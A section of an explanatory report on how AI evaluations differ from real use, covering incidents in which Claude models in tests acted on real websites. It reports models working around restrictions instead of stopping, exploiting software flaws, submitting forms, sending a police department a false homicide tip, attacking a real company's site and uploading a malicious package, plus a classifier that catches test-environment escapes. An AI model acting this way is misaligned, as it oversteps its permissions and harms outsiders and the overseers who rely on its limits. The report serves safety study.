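The trial missed the problem even though it took place in real conversations with ordinary users, so evaluation awareness is not needed to explain what happened. Replaying real conversations before the release would probably have produced the same flattering replies, but someone would still have had to grade them for flattery. Williams and colleagues therefore check for 20 known kinds of misconduct and also run an open-ended search for new ones.

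### Tests that reached real websites

Some tests turn into real use by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) lists examples such as using basic software flaws to run commands and submitting forms that the model should have left alone. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description.

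Anthropic called the impact minimal. A false tip would be harmless on an imitation website, but this one reached a real police force. It isn't clear that the models thought the websites were part of a test, and that belief could not explain every case. Some of the actions took place in internal use, as Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Such a belief may have mattered more in a group of earlier incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access". A configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The models also ran without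 the released products' cybersecurity safeguards, so they differed from the systems that customers use.

In the honeypot experiments, the signs of a test seem to have made models behave better. In a cybersecurity test, such signs may make a model behave worse, since attacking an imitation company does no harm and is often the task. The false statement about a simulation probably made the attacks more likely. A developer therefore can't assume a model always behaves at least as well in a test as in use.

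Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It has also built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures protect outsiders, but a test without live websites is less like real use, and a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

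OpenAI has tried to avoid this trade-off in tests of coding agents by having a second language model imitate the tools. The agent sends its commands and the second model invents the responses, so nothing reaches a live system. OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. When another program tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones, it picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would be chance. When the imitating model had less information, the figure was 11.6%. For the better result, the imitating model needed the original session and a copy of the project's files, which a company has for its own staff's work but not for a stranger's website.
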